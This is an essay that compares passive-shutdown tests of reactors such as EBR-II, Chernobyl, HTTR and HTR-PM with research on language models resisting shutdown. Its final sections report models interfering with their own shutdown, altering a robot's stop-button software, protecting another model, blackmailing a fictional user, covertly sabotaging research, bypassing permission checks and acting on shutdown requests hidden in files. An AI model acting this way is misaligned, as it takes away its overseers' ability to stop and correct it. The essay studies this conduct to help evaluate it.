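The 1989 paper reports a completed test for only one of the three types of overpower accident, a runaway of the main pumps. Lehto, Dean and Fryer, three EBR-II engineers, raised the flow from 32% to 100% in 20 seconds. Power climbed from about a third to about 90%, but the core outlet became cooler because the flow rose proportionally more. The feedback equation gives a final power of 86 to 94%, so the result supports the equation under conditions far from those of the April tests.

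The paper describes only a plan for testing the runaway rod. Staff would limit one rod to about four cents of reactivity, drive it quickly to the end of its travel, and see whether power rose by about 15% and stabilised, as their analysis predicted. There seems to be no published record that they ran this test before EBR-II closed in 1994. Even a successful test would have shown only how the reactor responded to a restricted rod. Nobody proposed driving an ordinary rod all the way in at full power, because the engineers already expected that to damage fuel.

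### A test at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine also ran a test with some protections bypassed. They wanted to find out whether a turbine coasting to a stop could keep cooling pumps running after a loss of outside power. EBR-II's spinning generators had done a similar job three weeks earlier.

A Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg considered the plan sensible in principle. Its 1991 findings are annexed to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7. The designers' safety case relied on the coasting turbine, yet Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a test of it. In a 1982 test at the neighbouring Unit 3, the electricity hadn't lasted long enough, and staff had tried improved equipment in 1984 and 1985. The commission blamed the planners' ignorance of how the reactor would behave under the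 test conditions.

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite blocks slow the neutrons and water boils in tubes that run through the graphite. Steam is much less dense than water, so it absorbs far fewer neutrons. When the water boils away, the graphite still slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction speeds up. Engineers call steam bubbles voids, and they call this the positive void effect. The added power boils more water, which raises the power further.

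Boiling instead reduces the power of a reactor that relies on its water to slow the neutrons. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) recounts that engineers once expected steam to make any reactor behave erratically. Samuel Untermyer, an Argonne scientist, suspected that boiling would slow the reaction in an overheating core after he saw what happened when a control rod came out by accident at a small reactor in Chicago. The BORAX experiments in Idaho tested this by pulling rods out of a water-cooled reactor, and the boiling did slow the reaction.

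In an RBMK, whether losing water raised or lowered reactivity depended on the age of the core. INSAG-7 puts the change from losing all the water at about −2$ for fresh fuel and +4$ to +5$ once the reactor had settled into normal refuelling. An increase of one dollar is already too much for ordinary control. A new core contained extra neutron absorbers, which staff removed as the fuel burned. In measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the effect of losing water was slightly negative with 211 of these absorbers in place and about +5$ with 32. A successful passive shutdown test on a new RBMK would therefore not have shown how the same reactor would behave two years later.

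The designers had expected the reactor to shut itself down if it lost its water. Their calculations showed reactivity rising to about +2$ and then turning negative as the last of the water disappeared, so they did not analyse how to stop the chain reaction after a large leak. Later calculations, some from before the accident, gave +5$ with the water gone. Measurements from 1973 onward had also shown large positive values, but the designers, operators and regulator did not give them enough weight.

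### The emergency stop

The test plan called for 700 megawatts of heat. A request from the Kiev grid controller delayed the test and kept the reactor at half power for about eleven hours. When staff later switched power control systems, power fell to about 30 megawatts. They raised it to 200 megawatts, about 6% of full power, and decided to run the test at that level.

Xenon, a strong neutron absorber that builds up after a cut in power, was now slowing the reaction, so staff had to withdraw most of the control rods. All eight main pumps were running, so the flow was above normal, and the water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling. A small rise in power would therefore make a lot of steam.

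The operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but a calculation after the accident gave eight. Operators got this figure from a computer about 50 metres from the control desk, which took 10 to 15 minutes to update it. They understood the rule mainly as a way to keep power evenly spread, and did not know that withdrawing rods also strengthened the void effect and could make the emergency stop dangerous. Cutting power to the motors at EBR-II had prevented the rods from being moved by mistake, whereas Chernobyl relied on a written limit that staff could not readily check they were obeying.

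The turbine's steam valves closed at 01:23:04. Four of the eight pumps began to slow, and over the next 35 seconds the total flow fell by 10 to 15%. At 01:23:40 an engineer pressed the emergency stop button, though the commission could not establish why. Three seconds later the instruments registered power rising rapidly past 530 megawatts. After another six seconds, an alarm indicated that at least one fuel channel had burst.

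The rods were meant to reduce the power, but they first raised reactivity in the lower part of the core. Each had a long absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the absorber was withdrawn, which made the rod more effective in normal use. With the rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there rose before the absorber had gone far enough to lower it.

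At the rods' speed of about 0.4 metres per second, the graphite took around three seconds to pass through that water, and full insertion took 18 seconds. The effect depended on where the rods started. The commission cites calculations that the emergency stop strongly reduced reactivity with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, but added reactivity for the first eight seconds with the equivalent of seven. The upper and lower halves of the core also behaved almost as separate reactors that night, so power could rise at the bottom while it fell at the top.

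Engineers had found this "positive scram" effect in late 1983, during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4 and of an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and proposed that no more than 150 rods should be fully withdrawn, but nobody imposed the limit. It might not have been enough, since the commission calculated that it would still have allowed a reserve of three to five rods, well below the existing minimum of 15.

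### What started the power surge

INSAG-7 does not settle what triggered the accident. The IAEA's advisory group thought that the falling coolant flow had probably produced some extra steam and that the rods had then probably made the decisive contribution. The Shteynberg commission found that power had not risen before the button was pressed and that the extra steam had made a negligible difference up to then, so it concluded that the emergency stop started the accident. Other Soviet specialists maintained that some disturbance to the cooling must have contributed.

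Independent calculations support the rod explanation, at least for the first seconds. *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect Relevant to the Chernobyl Accident Simulation* used CRONOS, a French three-dimensional computer model, and its results agreed well with the simulation annexed to INSAG-7. The agreement depends on assuming that, when the rods moved, power was distributed through the core much as the plant's monitoring system had recorded it about two minutes earlier, and nobody can now measure the actual distribution at that moment.

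The bypassed protections mattered less than investigators first thought. Staff had blocked a trip that would have scrammed the reactor when the turbine stopped, and in 1986 the IAEA's group wrote that this trip "would have saved the reactor". By 1992 the group had changed its mind, because the trip would have inserted the same rods into the same core and might have destroyed the reactor about half a minute earlier. Staff had also disconnected the emergency core cooling, but the group thought this had no effect on how the accident started or developed.

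Keeping an outside cutoff armed during a passive stop test, as suggested earlier, helps only if the cutoff is safe in every state the test might reach. The EBR-II team had tested the scram in 1984, before trying to shut the reactor down without one. At Chernobyl, staff changed the test conditions on the spot and reached a state in which nobody had analysed the emergency stop. INSAG-7 still calls this badly misjudged, although it shifts much of the blame from the operators to the design and the officials who had left known defects in place.

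The repairs changed both the physics and the controls. Soviet authorities told the IAEA that they had added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and increased the fuel's enrichment, which reduced the void effect. They replaced the rods with a design that left no column of water at the bottom, and cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. They also installed 24 fast rods that could remove more than 2$ of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds, and banned steady operation below 700 megawatts.

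### Did EBR-II simulate Chernobyl?

Idaho National Laboratory describes EBR-II's staff as "simulating the failures that caused core meltdowns at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island" when they shut down the pumps. Kotek similarly writes that the tests induced the kind of conditions that led to the Chernobyl disaster three weeks later.

Neither description is right about Chernobyl. EBR-II started at full power and lost almost all its forced flow while its control rods stayed in place. Chernobyl's Unit 4 started at 6% of full power with more than its normal flow and lost a small part of that flow before nearly all its rods moved. Its fuel failed in a power surge. A test of uncontrolled rod withdrawal would have imitated Chernobyl more closely, but EBR-II's engineers had left that for later. The comparison with Three Mile Island is also loose, because that reactor had already scrammed when decay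 heat melted much of its core, after water escaped through a stuck valve.

In both the EBR-II and Chernobyl tests, pumps ran down on energy stored in a spinning machine, and the coolant got hotter as the flow fell. The hotter coolant weakened the chain reaction at EBR-II but strengthened it in an RBMK with a used core and almost all its rods out.

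## HTTR and HTR-PM: later reactor tests and what regulators make of them

Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) slows its neutrons with graphite, as the Chernobyl reactor did, but is cooled by helium instead of water. Helium absorbs almost no neutrons, so losing it does not speed up the chain reaction as losing water did at Chernobyl. Overheating slows the reaction, as at EBR-II. On 27 March 2024 the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) tested this at the reactor's full thermal power of 30 megawatts. Staff stopped every circulator that blows helium through the core and prevented the control rods from going in.

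### The chain reaction came back

Power fell to almost zero within 15 minutes, according to JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025). The fuel got hotter at first but stayed below its design limit of 1,600°C. The limit is high because the uranium in reactors of this type is in tiny grains, each coated with layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in the radioactive material. JAEA calculated that the fuel later settled at about 800°C.

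About 14 hours after the test began, the chain reaction restarted by itself, which engineers call a return to criticality. Power rose, then levelled off at about 1.2% of full power, or 360 kilowatts.

The reaction restarted for two reasons. High temperature had stopped it, and this feedback weakened as the core cooled. Meanwhile, the xenon that had built up after the drop in power, as it did at Chernobyl, was decaying and so absorbing fewer neutrons. Once these changes had raised reactivity back to zero, the renewed reaction warmed the core again, which kept the reaction in check. The power settled at the level where the core produced heat as fast as it lost it.

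The Nuclear Energy Agency coordinates the HTTR tests as an international project, and NEA's *LOFC* reports that the reactor became critical again in all three. Feedback therefore left the reactor at a stable low power, not fully shut down. That state is safe as long as heat can escape, but staff would still have to insert the rods to turn the reactor off for good. Anyone who stopped watching after an hour would have recorded a complete shutdown. A test of an AI agent would likewise have to run long enough to catch a scheduled program that restarts the agent overnight.

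In the full-power test of March 2024, a separate system that cools the outside of the HTTR's reactor vessel also helped remove heat. Staff left it running, according to JAEA's list of the tests. They had switched it off together with the circulators in January 2022, but only at 9 megawatts, 30% of full power. The first test, in December 2010, was also at 9 megawatts, with the vessel cooling on. JAEA describes the 2024 test as a loss of both shutdown and cooling, which is accurate for the helium flow but not for the vessel cooling. The EBR-II team made a similar compromise by leaving its auxiliary pump running in the severest test.

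### HTR-PM: a test of cooling

The HTTR is an experimental reactor, whereas China's HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong province, is a commercial power station in which two helium-cooled reactors drive one turbine. The fuel grains are embedded in graphite balls 6 centimetres across, which move down through the core while the reactor runs. On 13 August 2023, engineers from Tsinghua University cut the power to one reactor's helium circulator and feedwater pump while the reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat. On 1 September they did the same to the other reactor.

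In both tests, the loss of power triggered the protection system, which scrammed the reactor by inserting the control rods, according to GRS's *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, attributes the fall in power to the shutdown rods as well as to feedback. The tests therefore could not show the effect of feedback alone, but they showed whether a commercial-size reactor could remove its decay heat without pumps or circulators, much as EBR-II's scram test of June 1984 had done for a small reactor.

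The Tsinghua team accurately described their purpose in switching off the power, which was "to see if the decay heat can be removed passively", as quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*. Both reactors cooled down naturally. The result matters because earlier demonstrations of this kind of cooling used test reactors of 45 megawatts or less, and especially because decay heat caused the damage at Fukushima. The team's broader claim, that the tests established "commercial-scale inherent safety", is more easily misread as a claim about shutdown.

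The test conditions were also milder than they could have been. GRS gives each reactor's capacity as 250 megawatts, which would mean that the tests ran at 80% of it. At full capacity, the reactors would have produced a quarter more decay heat. Staff continued to control the helium pressure to protect equipment, and the helium stayed in the reactor, where it could carry heat by natural circulation. GRS relies on calculations for an accident in which the helium escapes, though it considers simple ones enough to show that passive cooling would still work.

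Following the IAEA's advice from 1991, GRS declines to call the HTR-PM as a whole inherently safe, and applies the term only to particular accidents that the design rules out. The 2023 tests did not cover leaks of air or water into the core:

- Air can corrode the hot graphite. Much of it would get in early only if two leaks opened at once and created a draught like a chimney's, which GRS considers relatively unlikely.
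- Water in the steam generator is at higher pressure than the helium, so a leak could push water or steam into the core. There it would raise reactivity, corrode graphite and possibly force safety valves open. The designers placed the steam generator lower than the reactor and provided ways to isolate it and release its pressure.

A water leak would make the reactor harder to shut down as well as to cool, because the leak would add reactivity that feedback would have to overcome. Feedback would also have to overcome added reactivity in the overpower accidents that EBR-II's engineers left for later.

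GRS also points out that the HTR-PM has no pressure-tight containment building. The design relies on the coatings around the fuel grains to hold in nearly all the radioactive material, and on filters to catch most of what escapes. Regulators wrote many of their rules for water-cooled reactors, on the assumption that fuel can melt and that a strong building will contain the radioactive material it releases. They now have to decide how far to rely on the fuel coatings instead.

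### The price of a core that cools itself

The HTR-PM can lose its decay heat without pumps because its core produces little heat per cubic metre. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives the power density as about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly one thirtieth of that in a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. At that density, a 250-megawatt core takes up about 78 cubic metres, rather than the 2.6 or so it would need in a pressurised water reactor. When decay heat has fallen to 1% of full power, each cubic metre of the HTR-PM's core produces about 32 kilowatts, compared with nearly a megawatt in the water reactor.

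A bigger core of the same kind does not keep this advantage. Heat escapes through the surface, and a core twice as large in every direction has eight times the volume but only four times the surface. The HTR-PM's designers therefore limit the diameter and power of each core, and add reactors to generate more electricity.

That means more steel and graphite for every megawatt. The Tsinghua researchers put the HTR-PM's generating cost at about 20% above that of commercial pressurised water plants, and expect mass production to close the gap. The 20% doesn't isolate the cost of passive cooling, because the HTR-PM is also the first plant of its kind. Critics of new reactors also recognise the trade-off between passive cooling and cost. Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, notes in *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better* (2021)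 that enlarging a core without raising its power could make it easier to cool in an accident but also more expensive. AI developers may face a similar choice if the agents that are easiest to stop turn out to be less capable.

### From a small core to a large one

Natrium, the sodium-cooled reactor that the American company TerraPower is building in Kemmerer, Wyoming, is instead designed to be large. Its planned output is 840 megawatts of heat and 345 of electricity, so its core would be more than 13 times as powerful as EBR-II's. Lyman objects that nobody has demonstrated either Natrium or PRISM, an older General Electric design from the same family, at full scale. He describes Natrium as essentially a larger version of a 300-megawatt test reactor that the Department of Energy was still planning in 2021.

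Argonne's engineers had already argued in 1987 that larger metal-fuelled reactors should behave like EBR-II, because the response comes from the way metal conducts heat and expands. The argument has some merit, since a fuel pin conducts heat just as well when thousands more surround it, and steel expands by the same amount per degree in a core of any size.

In a core as small as EBR-II's, many neutrons are close to the edge, so when the sodium expands or boils away, more of them escape and the reaction slows. In a large core, fewer neutrons can reach the edge. Losing sodium there also leaves the remaining neutrons moving faster, which strengthens the reaction and can outweigh the effect of the increased escape.

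Between 1986 and 1988, Brookhaven National Laboratory, working for the NRC, checked the designers' calculations for PRISM and SAFR, a rival design from Rockwell International. In *Summary of Advanced LMR Evaluations*, Van Tuyle, Slovik and colleagues (1989) found that sodium boiling would add reactivity in both. They called EBR-II "the more unusual core" and warned that extrapolating from it "is not a trivial process". Losing sodium strongly reduced reactivity in EBR-II, which also had very little Doppler feedback, the tendency of hot uranium to capture more neutrons without splitting. This small Doppler effect had helped it survive the loss of flow.

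Brookhaven nevertheless confirmed most of the designers' results. In its computer model, PRISM had significant safety margins in all three basic accidents without a scram: a loss of heat sink, a loss of flow and a rise in power. The margin was smallest for the loss of flow. PRISM's electromagnetic pumps have no heavy moving parts to keep them going after a power failure, so four spinning machines would supply them with electricity as the machines slowed down. If one of the four failed, the margin almost disappeared. Van Tuyle and colleagues thought the chance of such a failure had to be significant, and advised General Electric to redesign the plant to survive it. EBR-II had also needed a slow rundown to survive, and the Brookhaven result shows that a larger reactor could lose almost all of its margin when only part of the rundown was missing.

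SAFR had a different weakness, because jammed rods could both prevent a scram and weaken the feedback its designers counted on. They expected hot sodium to lengthen the rods' drive lines quickly, which would push the absorbers further into the core. SAFR also ran hotter than PRISM, to convert 40% of its heat into electricity instead of 32%, and had smaller margins as a result.

Brookhaven's check was only partly independent, because the analysts used feedback values from the design teams. They first compared these values with those of other reactors and made two simple estimates of their own. They thought the values were probably reasonably accurate but wanted large margins to cover the uncertainty. They had fewer doubts about the removal of decay heat. Air flowing past the reactor vessel would cool it at least as well as the designers claimed, even with some of the air passages blocked,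 and there would be many hours to clear a total blockage.

### An intermediate step that tested something else

The Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF), a sodium-cooled reactor in Washington State, might have settled part of the argument. Its power was 400 megawatts, more than six times EBR-II's. *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* (Lucoff, 1987) reports that staff ran loss-of-flow tests there without a scram in July 1986, starting from as much as 50% power.

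For these tests they added nine gas expansion modules, which are gas-filled pipes sealed at the top and open at the bottom to the pressurised sodium. While the pumps run, they push sodium up each pipe beside the core, where it scatters escaping neutrons back. When the pumps stop, the gas expands and pushes the sodium down without any sensor or signal, so more neutrons escape.

The modules worked well. In the test from 50% power with no pumping, the monitored fuel assembly stayed cooler than predicted. But Lucoff acknowledged that the modules overwhelmed the natural feedback, and called for more tests without them. The FFTF also used oxide fuel, so the tests could not show whether the feedback in a metal-fuelled core would still work in a larger one.

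They did show how a test result might carry over from one reactor to another. In Lucoff's view, engineers can do this by checking a computer model against a real reactor and then using it to predict a different one. The modules are a small example of why the checking matters. Calculations before the tests gave each module a worth of 19.2 cents of reactivity, about a third more than the 14.5 cents that staff measured. A later, more detailed model of the 50% test came within 22°C of the peak temperature, but that calculation was done after the measurement.

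Lucoff also wanted a routine way to check feedback during a reactor's life without repeating the dangerous test. Staff could change power, flow and inlet temperature slightly and measure how far a control rod had to move to compensate. Staff at the FFTF had already made almost 200 of these measurements. Such checks would have been valuable for an RBMK, where the effect of losing water changed as the fuel aged.

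The physical mechanism therefore transfers from EBR-II to Natrium much more reliably than the safety margin does. Engineers have good reason to expect a hot metal-fuelled core to reduce its own power, but whether it does so quickly enough when one pump fails early depends on the design. Lyman's objection is strongest on the question of speed, although a calculation that engineers have tested against several reactors is much better than no evidence.

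### What the American rule requires

Federal regulations do not require a full-scale demonstration. The relevant rule, 10 CFR 50.43(e), covers reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or that rely on "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" for safety. eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* gives two ways to comply.

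An applicant can demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, test programmes, operating experience or a combination of these. The applicant must also show that the features work acceptably together, and have enough data to check its computer models over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents. Alternatively, it can test a prototype plant over the same range. The regulations define a prototype as similar to the standard design "in all features and size" (eCFR), but allow extra safety equipment to protect people during testing. EBR-II's special XX09 scram served the same purpose in 1986.

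In both cases the range must include "equilibrium core conditions", the settled mix of newer and older fuel that a reactor reaches after repeated refuelling. Tests on a new core alone would therefore not be enough.

A company that has never built its reactor at full size can take the first route if the NRC accepts its analysis and smaller tests. Lyman argues that a key question is the extent to which regulators require extra layers of protection where there is little or no operating experience. The NRC's newer licensing rules in Part 53, reproduced by CustomsMobile, offer a similar choice among analysis, tests, prototypes and experience. More changes may follow, because the agency has proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

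Section 50.43(e) governs how an applicant proves that a safety feature works, and does not mention scram systems. The new designs still have them. GRS lists control of reactivity among the functions that every gas-cooled reactor must ensure, like every water-cooled one, and the HTR-PM's rods dropped automatically in both tests. Natrium has more than one kind of scram mechanism, so its application does not show whether the NRC would license a reactor without any. Designers have so far relied on scram first and on feedback as the backup if scram fails, the reverse of what Planchon and colleagues suggested in 1987.

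### Natrium's licence so far

TerraPower applied for a construction permit in March 2024. The NRC (2026) authorised it on 4 March 2026, and its staff issued it five days later. Work on the plant itself began in April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The article describes the permit as the first US approval in more than 40 years of a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water. In June the design entered Britain's assessment process for new reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026).

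A construction permit allows a company to build before the design is final. In its draft safety evaluation, the NRC staff explains that the applicant may still describe the design at a conceptual level. An applicant can ask the agency to approve particular safety features at this stage, but TerraPower did not. The staff therefore made no finding on the safety of any of them, according to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025). Section 50.43(e) does not apply yet, because it covers operating licences and several other kinds of approval but not construction permits.

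The NRC's independent advisory committee supported the permit but listed subjects that need special attention before the plant can operate, including how the reactor responds to reactivity accidents, evidence that the passive cooling works, protection against sodium fires, and the size of the safety margins. These subjects overlap heavily with the doubts Brookhaven raised about PRISM in 1989 and with the overpower tests EBR-II's engineers had yet to run.

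The lead contractor left the Natrium project in September 2026. TerraPower said construction would continue while it looked for a replacement, and it kept its target of putting the plant into service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*). The Department of Energy's original target was 2027.

In November the NRC also issued a construction permit for four Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, as reported in World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Like the HTR-PM, the Xe-100 is cooled by helium and has fuel in graphite balls. Its power, about 200 megawatts of heat, matches that of the Chinese tests, so size is much less of a problem for it than for Natrium. But the Chinese engineers dropped the control rods in their tests, and the HTTR, where staff held the rods out, has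 less than a sixth of the Xe-100's power.

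## Shutdown tests on language models

When operators stopped the HTTR's helium circulators, only physical processes determined how the core responded. An AI agent can read a notice that its machine is about to shut down and act before the shutdown happens. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested how often language models would interfere with their own shutdown.

### Palisade's experiments

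Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave each model a deliberately dull task, a set of simple maths problems to work through on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer would shut down. The shutdown program was on the same machine, where the model could access it. o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 trials.

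The team had not told o3 to permit the shutdown, so it added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all from OpenAI, still interfered in some trials. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial that included the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without it.

Some readers objected that the models had conflicting instructions, since they couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. The team then wrote four firmer versions of the shutdown instruction. All four told the model to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and the firmest gave this priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording generally reduced interference, but codex-mini, an OpenAI model for programming, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of trials with one of these versions.

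Other changes had unexpected effects. OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, more weight than a user's message. Yet the models interfered more often when the team moved the shutdown instruction into the system prompt. Setting the models to reason for longer made little difference to most of them but more than doubled o4-mini's interference rate, the opposite of what the team expected. Interference also rose substantially in every model tested with a warning that it would never run again, although the team thought the models probably identified that scenario as fiction.

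*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a later, larger study of 13 models with more than 100,000 trials. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises its results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). When given no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 interfered with it in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message instructed them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the message explained that the shutdown should interrupt the task, and 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over everything else.

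Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose rate rose from 93% to 97% under the firmest wording. The two accounts may describe tests that put the instruction in different places, since Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message. If both are right, Grok 4's rate ranged from 2% to 97% under instructions that any human reader would have understood the same way.

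### Ambiguous instructions or a habit of finishing

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what their users wanted. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes their own version of the experiment, which they ran mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was the command that would trigger the shutdown. A model that looked around first and then ran the command counted as a failure.

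By that measure, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 trials when it had no advance instruction, and in 84% when the researchers had told it beforehand to accept a shutdown. In the remaining 16%, Gemini always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress in the reasoning it wrote before acting. The researchers then wrote a clearer instruction, telling the model that the shutdown took precedence over everything else and that it should keep requesting the next problem, which was how the shutdown would happen. With this instruction, Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials. It still complied every time when they told it that a newer model would replace it, and o3 and o4-mini did not interfere either. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown notice arrived after they had finished the problems.

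The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. They found little evidence that the models had aims of their own, but they saw a risk that an agent could do harm that neither it nor its user intended. They did not claim that their wording would work in other settings.

According to Live Science, Palisade answered that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour could be the whole explanation. It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. During this stage, some models may have learned to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully.

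A commenter on Schlatter and colleagues' post tested a similar idea by rewriting the instructions as a scoring rule. The model would earn points for the maths, but once a shutdown notice arrived, it would earn them only for letting the shutdown happen. o3 and o4-mini never interfered with the shutdown in 100 trials each, and codex-mini did so once. Adding the warning that the model would never run again barely changed the results. The commenter had refined the wording on two of the models, so their scores are weaker evidence, but o3's result supports the view that models resist shutdown out of a habit of finishing tasks rather than a drive to survive.

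The two explanations are similar, and someone who urgently needs to stop an agent may not care which is right. It is more troubling that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the Google DeepMind team's own when the team tried them in its version of the experiment. Both sets seem clear to a person, and an employee trying to halt an agent in an emergency has no time to find out which one works.

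### Tests in 2026

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which Palisade Research also had a language model control a robot dog and patrol a room. A large red button in the room would shut the robot down. When the model saw a person press the button, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few for a precise estimate, and the result is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Instructing the model to allow the shutdown reduced interference in simulation but didn't eliminate it. Because the model could alter the software behind the physical button, the shutdown still depended on the model's cooperation.

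In another set of experiments, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested how models respond when a different model faces shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered to protect a model it had previously dealt with on friendly terms. A separate Google DeepMind study had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when the prompt did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that their prompts did not stress it either. A habit of finishing assigned tasks therefore doesn't easily explain these results.

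The broadest test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), came in October. It inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents working on programming tasks and tested how a model responded. The recordings came from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions with an agent. The 63,000 tests covered seven models, six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator.

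Models failed to stop in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the tests from developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had failure rates of 0.3% or less in all three. In some of the failures, including about 61% of those in the developers' sessions, the model had already confirmed the signature. In one case Kimi K3, a Chinese model, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

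The team had also run a smaller set of tests without the signature check, so the request arrived as plain text from an unknown sender. In a third experiment, they hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the model read during its task, as an attacker might, and the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
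|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears second most obedient in the middle column, but an attacker could have stopped it most of the time. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a hidden request, and some of its 23% may reflect the same caution about unidentified senders. That caution is unlikely to be the full explanation. Across all the models and both benchmarks, in 77% of the failures without a signature check, the model carried on with the task without refusing or postponing the shutdown.

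### What developers report

Developers publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives no separate figure for shutdown, but it reports related behaviour, including findings from monitoring Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety filter or a faulty permission check, or started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that these actions served the user's task and found no long-running attempt to evade oversight. Monitoring provides evidence from real work, which staged tests cannot, but it is weak evidence about shutdown unless somebody was trying to stop the model at the time.

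In an earlier and more notorious result, from 2025, experimenters found that models from several companies would blackmail a fictional user to avoid a shutdown. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. They looked for new failures and found several, including covert sabotage of a research project by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They caution that another model's low failure rate may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would have provoked the failure.

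After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test for a related behaviour, in which a model facing a very hard task goes beyond the targets it has permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI cautions in the change log for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

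### How much a rate of zero shows

If a model fails to stop with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So n trials without a failure are evidence, at 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Google DeepMind's 1,000 trials of Gemini without a failure therefore put its rate below roughly 0.3%. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in a scenario, and 20 runs without a failure would only show that the rate is below about 14%.

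These limits apply only to more trials of the same kind. Fable 5's rate of 0.0% on Terminal-Bench came from 3,000 tests. If none of them failed and all were independent, its true rate would be below 0.1%. The tests were not fully independent, because they used only 50 tasks, but removing the signature check mattered much more. When Biyani and colleagues removed it, the rate was 23%, at least 230 times the 0.1% limit. Another 3,000 tests with the check in place would not have helped predict that rate.

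EBR-II's two loss-of-flow runs from full power are better evidence than thousands of trials on a language model, because the engineers could check a physical theory against temperatures measured throughout each run. When the measurements agreed with the theory, the engineers also learned something about milder losses of flow that they never tested.

Testers of language models have nothing comparable. Palisade's researchers couldn't predict whether longer reasoning would make o4-mini interfere with shutdown more or less. In most trials, testers can record only the outcome and sometimes the model's written explanation, which may not match the actual cause. Even after trying many wordings of a prompt, they may still be unable to predict the effect of the next one.

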